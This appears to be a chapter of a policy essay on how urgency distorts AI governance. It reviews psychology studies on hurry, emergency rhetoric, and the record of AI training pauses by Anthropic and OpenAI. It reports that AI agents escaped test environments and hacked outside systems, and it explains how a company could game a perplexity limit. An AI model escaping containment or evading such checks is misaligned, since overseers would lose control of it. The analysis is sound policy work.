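| Route of appeal | Who can overturn the order, and how soon? | A court hears companies and other affected people within weeks |

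Governments often treat a promise to review a law as a substitute for an expiry date. New Humanist praises the European Union's AI Act for its clear rules and its passage through an elected parliament, but notes that it has periodic reviews and no hard expiry date. Legislators may leave a law in place even after a review finds that it has failed, but once a law expires, its supporters have to make their case again.

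AI training would resume by default when the pause expired, even if the danger had grown and the legislature was deadlocked. That is a reason to schedule the vote several months before the end of the year, when members will have most of the evidence and still have time to act.

If danger signs appeared before any law existed, a president with a plausible legal basis could halt training for a few weeks while the legislature met. That would be much easier to defend than ordering a halt for the whole year, since legislators can pass a short law within weeks when they agree. If they considered the delay and rejected it, the president could no longer cite lack of time as a reason to act without them.

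Appeals against an order to delay training need unusual rules. Ordinary litigation can easily take more than a year, so a company might not win until the delay had ended. But if the court suspended the order while it heard the case, the company could train the model the government feared. The fairest arrangement is to keep the order in force during the appeal and require a ruling within a month or so.

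## How a sense of emergency distorts judgement

A legislature can follow every procedure and still decide badly if its members are too hurried or frightened to think clearly. Critics of drastic AI policy often suspect that hurry or fear has clouded the judgement of people who expect an intelligence explosion. Psychologists have tested how hurry affects moral decisions, but their results are weaker and more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

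### People in a hurry

In the best-known study, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to the next building to record it. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger after two religious officials have passed him by. The others were to speak on careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. The experimenters had placed a man along the route, slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

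Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who thought they were late. There were only 40 students, and the published averages imply that 8 had time to spare, 22 were in the middle group and 10 thought they were late. The 10% is therefore a single student, and it would have been 30% if two more had helped.

In the study, 53% of the students preparing a talk on the Good Samaritan offered help, against 29% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 40 people is too small to show that it was due to chance. The result therefore doesn't show that thinking about the Good Samaritan fails to make people kinder, though people often retell the study as proof of that.

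Darley and Batson thought the hurried students failed to help for reasons other than callousness. Almost all of them said afterwards that the man might have needed help, but some had not realised this as they walked past. Others arrived anxious, apparently torn between stopping for the man and reaching the experimenter who was waiting for them. A follow-up by Batson and colleagues, *Failure to Help When in a Hurry* (1978), supported this second explanation. Hurry reduced helping most when students believed the experimenter was counting on them. People who hurry to prevent a catastrophe also believe that others are counting on them, and they too may pass by someone who needs help.

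In a recent experiment, people chose to help more often under time pressure, which seems to contradict the seminary study. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, gave 150 people at a Chinese university 30 imaginary situations in which they could drop an important task to help someone. They chose to help in 34% of cases with unlimited time, 62% with three seconds to choose, and 69% with 1.9 seconds. But they gave up nothing by helping, since they only had to press a key. Zhang and Huang also hurried the choice itself, while the seminary students were hurrying to do something else, so hurry may do the most harm when it comes from a competing goal.

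### Hurry and moral prohibitions

Other experiments test whether hurry makes people more willing to harm one person to save several. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas, such as whether someone in an overloaded lifeboat may throw a passenger overboard to save the rest. Half the students had at most eight seconds to answer, and the others had to think for three minutes. Three of the dilemmas involved using physical force against a victim as the means of saving the others. The hurried students rejected this 52% of the time, and the others 31%. When Suter and Hertwig simply told some of another 80 students to answer quickly and the rest to take their time, the figures were 50% and 32%. Hurry made no clear difference in the other seven dilemmas.

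If this result is right, hurried people keep to moral prohibitions more firmly, and someone with months to build a justification for sabotage is more worrying than someone who must decide in a moment. But people under time pressure may just say no to difficult questions, as Cummins and Cummins point out in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, where they found a similar effect. That would explain the result more simply, because "no" was always the answer that respected the prohibition in these dilemmas.

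Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some had to answer within 35 seconds, while the rest waited 35 seconds before answering. People approved of sacrificing one person to save others 48.6% of the time under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In individual dilemmas, the share who would push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley rose from 15% to 25% under time pressure, but the share who would throw someone out of a lifeboat fell from 51% to 46%.

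Tinghög and colleagues may have missed an effect of stronger time pressure, because their limit of 35 seconds was generous. They checked that time pressure made people more intuitive, but in a separate session with a seven-second limit. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* used an eight-second limit and also found no effect, though with 53 people it could have detected only a large one. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found the reverse of the Basel result among 119 Japanese students. Approval of the sacrifice fell from 53% for quick answers to 44% after deliberation, and to 37% after a group discussion.

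*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Researchers had rushed participants, distracted them, tired them out or encouraged them to reflect. The average effect was in the direction Suter and Hertwig found, but it was only 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. If opinion were evenly split, an effect that size would change the answers of two or three people in a hundred. Small studies with the opposite result seemed to be missing from the journals, and when Rehren corrected for this, the average effect disappeared.

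Time pressure can seem to change people's decisions when it doesn't, as research on cooperation shows. A 2012 experiment found that people gave more to a common project when they had to decide quickly. The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 replications and found almost no difference between the hurried and delayed groups. But when the analysis left out people who had missed the time limits, as the original had, the hurried group seemed to give about ten percentage points more. About two thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline, and those who met it may have been more generous to begin with. Researchers could easily make the same mistake about AI policy. If the officials who respond fastest to a warning also make the boldest decisions, it may be because bold people act faster, rather than because urgency made them bold.

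Urgency can also distort how people choose between tasks. In *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), consumer researchers Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee report five experiments in which many people chose a task with a smaller reward because the offer was about to expire, even though the deadline gave them no good reason to prefer it. The effect was weaker when the researchers drew attention to the rewards. An official might similarly spend a week answering a consultation that closes on Friday and put off work on detecting secret training runs, which has no deadline.

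Laboratory experiments that put people under pressure for seconds are weak evidence about decisions made over years of expected change. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in two years can sleep on a decision, consult opponents and reverse it next month. But their sense of emergency doesn't end after an hour, and their colleagues may share it. None of these experiments kept people under time pressure for a year, so they give no good reason to dismiss a person's judgement about AI merely because that person thinks time is short. The studies of the seminary students and of expiring offers are the most useful here, because they concern what people neglect when they don't have time to do everything.

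### Who calls it an emergency

Most people will never see the evidence about AI for themselves, so their sense of urgency depends on what others tell them. In *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (2015), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein asks scholars to study emergency claims instead of emergencies. Someone makes such a claim to an audience in a particular context, while others make competing claims, and the audience accepts, rejects or ignores it. Rubenstein accepts appeals to fear or pity as well as logic, but thinks a democratically legitimate claim can't rely on coercion or manipulation.

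One of her three worries about politics conducted this way is that, while people with little power can use emergency claims to get help, governments can also use them to justify what they already wanted to do. She cites Colin Powell's 2003 speech to the United Nations about Iraqi weapons, which turned out not to exist, and responses to gun violence in Chicago in 2014. The civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the situation in Chicago an "emergency state" and complained that there was no plan for reconstruction. The commentator Roland Martin wanted to send in the National Guard, so residents who hoped for investment could have got soldiers instead.

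Rubenstein also worries that emergency politics can neglect chronic harms. Audiences tend to recognise an emergency by comparing it with what is normal, so people whose situation has been bad for decades find it hard to convince others that it is an emergency. And because people with status and access are more likely to be heard, emergency politics can entrench existing hierarchies.

Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI was a national emergency and demanded "immediate and bold action from Congress". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare one and that no vote followed. The political situation favoured Sanders, since Democrats had just won both chambers and he was about to regain a committee chair. He was also speaking to voters and, according to Curi (2026) in *Bernie Sanders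 to declare AI a national emergency*, building a political strategy centred on human survival.

*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) gives more of the speech, in which Sanders said he was not an expert but was listening to experts, and quoted scientists, developers and chief executives. He saw "a real possibility" that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He also listed dangers to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. Some of these harms call for action on different timescales. Job losses spread over ten years may deserve a large response, but they are not an emergency in the sense that a loss of control next year would be.

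Sanders also suggested that recent outages in banking, air travel and email might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns. The administration had said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. If they turn out to have ordinary causes, people may trust his other warnings less, even though those rest on different evidence. He added that he would "rather be safe than sorry", which assumes a pause is the safe choice, and his opponents dispute that assumption.

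Rubenstein's worry about the strong applies to Sanders's speech because he can't control what others do with his claim that AI is an emergency. The president, who holds the formal emergency powers, could agree with him but conclude that America must build AI faster. In January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly because new technology would need so much power.

Her worry about chronic harms applies more to Sanders's proposals than to his remarks. He mentioned children and workers, but neither a pause on advanced AI nor the one-year delay would take existing chatbots out of use or stop employers from replacing staff with them. As for hierarchy, Sanders says that a few billionaires must not decide the future of AI, yet he cited company chiefs as authorities on its danger. An audience that accepts the emergency on their word may also give them more say in the response.

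Rubenstein's approach helps people see who gains from an emergency claim and who gets left out. None of this shows that Sanders was wrong, because a claim that suits a politician can still be true.

### Threats, risks and races

Securitisation theory, from international relations, explains how an emergency claim can change what a government is allowed to do. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes the steps. Someone presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something valuable, usually a nation, and calls for urgent action. If the audience agrees, it accepts measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy or unconstrained executive power. This can happen whether or not the threat is real, because the audience only has to be persuaded.

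Sanders described a threat to everyone's survival and demanded haste, but he asked Congress to pass a law rather than taking the last step, which is to bypass ordinary procedure.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 statements about AI from the US government, American technical organisations and experts, CNN and The New York Times. They distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Threat language typically identifies an enemy and supports exceptional measures. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and supports precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. They labelled passages by topic and counted how often topics appeared together. The table gives some of these counts, each also shown as a share of the topic's total.

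| Topic | Total | Together with regulation | Together with militarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,135 | 66 (5.8%) | 27 (2.4%) |
| Threat | 383 | 7 (1.8%) | 11 (2.9%) |
| Adversary | 255 | 1 (0.4%) | 18 (7.1%) |

Adjusted for how often each topic came up, regulation appeared with risk about three times as often as with threat, and militarisation appeared with adversaries about three times as often as with risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used risk language. Technical organisations tended to describe AI as a danger to all of humanity that countries had to address together. That view can conflict with treating AI as a national security matter, because a country that sees a rival as the threat will be reluctant to share information with it.

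Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk, through ordinary policymaking wherever they can. This is sensible advice, but their counts can't establish it, because they show only which ideas appear together in 25 selected texts, not which kind of language produces better laws. Patient risk management might also be too slow if an intelligence explosion were a year away.

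Governments can also use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. All three talk about safety and risk, but the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to optimise, and China as part of society's infrastructure. Guo and Zhang think these differences explain failures to coordinate better than disagreement over values does. Official texts may be a poor guide to what governments would do in a crisis, but negotiators could still all agree to a year's delay "for safety" and later find that one country meant a halt to training and another a halt to sales. Urgency makes such misunderstandings more likely because vague wording is quicker to agree on.

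Talk of a race is a common form of threat language. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that it can do harm even if nobody is seriously racing. A government that believes it is behind may cut corners on safety and refuse to cooperate, and its rivals may then do the same. An actual race would add a risk of conflict, whoever won. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest instead describing AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone.

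Race rhetoric has misled people before. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles, when the United States was well ahead. The comparison has limits, because AI companies really are competing and would continue to do so if everyone stopped calling it a race. But someone who says a rival is about to win should have evidence about that rival, not just a general sense that the race is close.

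### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and disinformation. This is a version of Rubenstein's worry about chronic harms, and part of it can be tested.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people worry less about the harms AI is already causing. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In general, people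 worried much more about the immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at one danger at a time. With 10,800 participants, it is also much stronger evidence than the Basel experiments on time pressure, which had 67 and 80. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people had read headlines. They did not measure how legislatures use their time or how foundations spend their money, both of which are limited. If a committee holds six hearings a year, each one on extinction leaves one fewer for other subjects, such as hiring software.

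The charge may still be right about institutions. Critics could test it by checking whether legislatures that debated extinction passed fewer laws on present harms, though both the debates and the laws could also increase as AI became more prominent. Sanders's speech covered both extinction and present harms, which suggests that a politician can use one concern to support the other.

### Slow to see a real emergency

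People can also fail to recognise an emergency because everyone around them seems calm. Bibb Latané and John Darley, who later co-wrote the seminary study, showed this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They let smoke into a waiting room while people filled in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three strangers waited together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each of the three had been as likely to speak up as a person alone, the figure would have been

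1 − (1 − 0.75)³ = 98%

When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, only one of the ten participants reported it. The groups were again small, but a plausible explanation is that each person saw that the others weren't alarmed and concluded that there was no danger.

Governments and AI companies could make the same mistake. A minister may feel reassured because no other country has acted, while ministers elsewhere feel reassured for the same reason. Fear of embarrassment makes this worse. Sanders expected people to call him an alarmist, and an official with a less secure job might wait for someone else to speak first.

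Habit also makes people slow, because every quiet year seems to show that the warnings were wrong. It is some evidence, but often not much. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that AI poses a serious danger, and that a real danger would have a 5% chance each year of causing a visible disaster before the worst one. After three years without a disaster, the probability of serious danger should be

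0.5 × 0.95³ ÷ (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5) = 46%

Three calm years should therefore lower the estimate by only four percentage points. They should lower it more if a real danger would probably give frequent warnings, and hardly at all if the danger would appear only once models became much more capable.

Commercial interest is another reason for inaction. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders writes that the AI industry has spent more than $185 million to ensure that government does nothing. Sanders is an opponent of the industry, and companies also lobby for particular rules, not only against regulation. But a company that earns money from each new model has a reason to find the evidence of danger inconclusive. Its employees may sincerely believe this, since they see their products work well every day. Commercial interest can also encourage alarm, because a warning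 that AI will soon be immensely powerful may attract investors.

The same person can be both hasty and complacent. One cause is the tendency to prefer expiring tasks, which keeps people busy with today's deadlines while they neglect a larger danger that has no deadline. For example, a regulator can rush through an order about last week's incident and do nothing to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

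### Checking one's own reasoning

Someone deciding on the one-year delay can't remove these distortions by trying to feel calmer or more alarmed. A few exercises may help, but most have little direct experimental support. The exception is looking at rewards as well as deadlines.

The simplest way to test whether urgency is the real reason for a position is to change the forecast date. A legislator who supports a delay because AI may outperform experts by 2028 can imagine that all forecasters expect this in 2040 instead. If she would still want the delay to start this year, urgency is not her real reason, and she should say what is. An opponent who argues that the forecasts are too uncertain can imagine that all forecasters expect it next spring. If he would still vote no, he should stop using that argument.

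Deadlines need the same scrutiny. The date on which a company plans to start training a more capable model is a real deadline for the delay, because acting afterwards would achieve less. The end of a news cycle is not a real deadline, and the end of a legislative session is somewhere in between, since members could extend it or return early. Writing down what each task would achieve, next to its due date, makes it harder to choose a task only because its deadline is near.

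It also helps to describe the proposal without the words "emergency", "race" and "existential". The case for the delay might then read: "Companies may soon train models that they can't control, and a year of research would probably reduce that danger by enough to justify the delay." A reader can dispute each part of that sentence and ask for evidence. "We are in an emergency and must act" is much harder to check. An opponent who says that America must not lose the race should likewise say which rival would catch up during the year and how far behind it is now.

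The seminary students who were in a hurry were less likely to help the man in the doorway, and people who feel urgency about AI policy may similarly overlook those their decisions affect. Supporters of the delay may overlook patients who might die before a cure arrives, as well as people whom existing AI systems are already harming. Opponents may not consider everyone who would bear the risk of the next model without having agreed to it. Someone in a hurry is unlikely to notice all of these people alone, so it is worth asking a person who disagrees to name those the plan overlooks.

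Groups should collect private estimates before anyone speaks. Suppose five members of a committee write down the chance of an early explosion as 10%, 25%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and a delay is worthwhile only if the chance is above 36%. The middle estimate of 40% narrowly favours the delay, and a five-point error would reverse that result. If the most senior member had begun by saying 10%, the others might have kept their higher figures to themselves, like the people in the smoky room experiment.

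Finally, opponents of the delay, like its supporters, can write down what evidence would change their minds and check that it would arrive in time to be useful.

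## Pauses, thresholds and speed limits in practice

People can agree on the terms of a pause in advance, as American stock exchanges do. If the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% in a day, the exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again if it falls by 13%, and at 20% they close until the next day. Regulators introduced the first rules of this kind after the crash of October 1987. In March 2020 the exchanges stopped trading four times, and nobody had to argue about whether the fall was bad enough.

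Anyone proposing a pause on AI should be able to answer five questions:

- What triggers it?
- How long does it last?
- What will people do with the time?
- Who verifies it?
- What ends it?

The stock-market rule answers all five questions. A fall in a public index triggers the halt, which ends after a set time, and traders use that time to find out what has happened. Verifying the halt is easy because the exchanges themselves run the trading. A pause on AI is much harder to design because there is no public index of AI danger and companies train their models where outsiders can't see.

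### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted companies to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

The letter is clear about how to use the time but weak on the other questions. The pause was to begin on publication, regardless of what tests of the models showed. The signatories wanted it to be verifiable and wanted governments to step in if companies refused, but they didn't say who would verify it or how. Six months was a minimum, and their only test for ending the pause was confidence that the risks were manageable.

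No leading company paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. He has since indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

The institute now asks for something different. In September 2026 its president wrote in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) that the urgency of the situation required "practical solutions". He called on every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. A company would need a licence both before developing a system and before releasing it. This approach gives a better answer than the letter did to what would end a halt, because a company could go ahead once it had shown its system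 was safe and controllable.

### Whether 2023 was too early

Amodei wants AI development to slow down now to gain an extra year or two. He does not make the same case for 2023 because, he argues, there was little to do with the time then. He writes that studying the risks of losing control in the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

He is probably mostly right about safety research. Nobody could have studied how a thousand agents coordinate to break out of a test before any model could do it. Researchers were already developing some methods on weaker models, such as ways of examining a model's internal workings, but six more months with GPT-4 would have taught them little about systems like those of 2026.

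But the signatories mainly wanted the time for rules and audits, and that work did not depend on more capable models. Engineers, lawyers and officials could have started designing inspections, tracking chips and drafting laws in 2023, but much of this work is still undone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately. In a comment published with the statement, Jasjeet Sekhon added that people must build such tools before they need them. In November, Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) still listed the technical foundations for a pause among the most urgent jobs, and said the pause itself might have to come within 6–12 months.

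Amodei's second reason for slowing down is that the public needs time to deliberate about AI, a reason that also applied in 2023. The safety rules he now wants from Congress, which include risk assessments and outside testing, are close to those the signatories wanted companies to write during the six-month pause they proposed.

Amodei could answer that preparing didn't require a pause, since governments could have paid for research on verification while companies kept training models. An early pause might also have made people less willing to accept a later one, as Bostrom fears. A defender of the letter would say that companies in a race don't spare their best people for audits, and that legislatures rarely hurry without a deadline. The three years since give this reply some support. Still, the objection shows only that preparation should have started in 2023, which doesn't refute Amodei's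 case against pausing that year.

Starting late could also make a pause harder to verify in three ways. Scher and colleagues argue that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI chips will spread, that their supply chain will become harder to control, and that AI will start improving itself quickly.

### A promise that did not last

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised a much better designed pause. The company would stop training more capable models if its models reached capability thresholds, fixed in advance, before it had the safeguards they required. The pause would last until Anthropic had built those safeguards. The weak point was verification, because Anthropic ran most of the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy.

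In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its later statements suggest that it was unwilling to pause unless its competitors did too. In June it raised the idea of a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic's conditions were that the other leading companies take part and that they have a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

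The one remaining promise to stop comes from Amodei, who wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a much weaker trigger than a threshold because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and they have strong reasons not to believe this. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to pause if it crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. Its safeguards might have been good enough to continue, but it had dropped the requirement about nine months before the question arose.

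Promises like this tend to fail because they become much more expensive to keep, and they can fail even when the company made them honestly. Suppose a company promises to stop for six months if its models reach a dangerous threshold. At the time, it sees a 10% chance of getting there soon, and stopping would cost $1 billion, so the promise has an expected cost of $100 million. Three years later, it has reached the threshold and its business is twenty times as large. Stopping would now cost a certain $20 billion, 200 times as much. The company's rivals are also closer behind, and its investors expect growth.

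In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that none of this excuses Anthropic, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei relies instead on what he calls a race to the top, in which good practice spreads because employees and customers reward it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race as well.

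Competition for staff can probably push companies to adopt practices that demand little of them, such as publishing a risk report. It is less likely to make them halt for six months, because a company that stops for that long may lose the lead that made people want to join it. A promise to stop if named rivals also stop is easier to keep, since the company never has to stop alone. Amodei says some forms of coordination on pacing are legally challenging, so companies may still need the government's help to make such an agreement.

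### OpenAI's two pauses

Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents from several leading companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into outside systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. On 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), using them with tools. It resumed on 1 October.

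An incident triggered the September pause. This kind of trigger is hard to dispute because nobody has to forecast anything, and the company can see what it needs to fix. But it protects people only if they can recover from the first serious incident.

OpenAI's use of the time looks better. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company no longer gives frontier models internet access during training. The company's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), adds that a central system can now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are real improvements, but OpenAI could have made both before anything went wrong. It also checked its own work and decided for itself when to start again.

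The September pause lasted only eleven days, but it covered far more of the company's work than delaying a single training run would have. This breadth matters when comparing the pause with what Anthropic did next.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. This delay applies to training, though some news reports described it as a delayed release. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.

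Anthropic delayed the release because it had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet, not because of an incident. It is using the time mainly to improve alignment and to make the model's weights harder to steal. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them has the model. Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

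Anthropic can extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. That is better than a fixed date, which would end the delay whether or not the work was done. But Anthropic has not said publicly what result would satisfy it, so outsiders can't tell whether ending the delay would mean it had met its standard or just run out of patience.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether anything has stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public announcement would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. Better evidence would come from the data that Anthropic proposes companies report in *Measurements for understanding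 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if companies coordinate on slowing down. If the share of computing power that goes to building more capable models stayed the same during a pause, the company would need to explain why. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access much like that of its employees, and they could check the figures.

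Its second measure is a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This rule is more precise than the delay because it takes effect when training ends and lasts a fixed number of days. But Anthropic calls it an experiment, so the company can lengthen it or drop it.

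### How much time these measures gain

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the training delay using their computer model of how AI research feeds back into AI progress. When they simulated postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while the rest of research and development continued, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

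That is about 6% of the 42 days, probably because staff can keep finding better methods and improving existing models before the training run starts. A run that starts in January can then use whatever they learned.

The group made similar estimates for waiting periods, assuming that companies keep to them throughout an intelligence explosion. For the longer period, it assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

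| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians from wide ranges. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Häggström's rough estimate for the 14-day wait was 84 days, because he assumed six more generations of models and no progress during each wait. The simulated delay is shorter because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

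None of this comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. On Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about two days. At that rate, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months after every new model. The wait would probably have to be even longer, because the 14-day wait produced more delay per day than the 60-day one.

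Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring the delay by what it could cost Anthropic, while Lifland is measuring it by how much later the danger arrives. Both can be right, which is bad news for voluntary pauses, since a company may give up a good part of its lead to gain the world a few days. (Investors seemed unworried, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.)

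But the estimate of two to three days does not count any progress on the delay's main goals, which were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. If better security stopped a hostile government from stealing the model, the six weeks would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. OpenAI's eleven-day halt may have slowed progress more than Anthropic's six-week delay did, because it stopped more of the work at once.

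### Amodei's rules for companies

A law could bind every company at once, so that none of them would lose by keeping to it. Amodei wants Congress to pass one that applies only to companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
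- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
- The government slows progress at the frontier, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research or by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

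The waiting period deals with urgency best, because it starts automatically and nobody first has to prove that a model is dangerous. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He also cites urgency as a reason not to let a weak federal law stop states from passing stricter ones.

Amodei prefers to slow the frontier with thresholds, because they reward companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers a limit on computing power, because he expects officials and companies to argue endlessly over whether a model is safe enough, given how immature the science of assessing risk is. Such a limit doesn't reward safety, since a careful company gets no more freedom than a careless one. But inspectors can already measure computing power, and nobody can yet measure safety reliably, so a law that has to work within a year or two would do better to start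 with the limit.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

In late November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of threshold. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Pachocki had already suggested using pretraining loss, or its equivalent, perplexity, together with other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone.

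OpenAI's proposal answers the question of what ends a pause better than the 2023 letter did, if companies choose the milestone beforehand. Urgency also affected how OpenAI made the proposal. The company published figures that help its competitors, and Pachocki said the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

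The main difficulty is the measure itself. In his reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, but thinks companies could easily game a limit based on it. He also thinks such a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which it would not cover.

The mathematics shows how a company could game it. To calculate the loss, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and average the results:

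loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that appeared. If the model gives a probability of zero to a token that then appears, both the loss and the perplexity are infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity.

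Anyone would notice that trick, but a company could cheat on a smaller scale. If it made its model badly wrong about one piece of text in every thousand, adding 100 to the loss on that piece, the average loss would rise by only 0.1. On the scale of OpenAI's published figures, where loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year, that would hide nearly eight months of progress. Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent auditors who can read the training code and try to bring out hidden abilities. Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether companies had kept to the limits.

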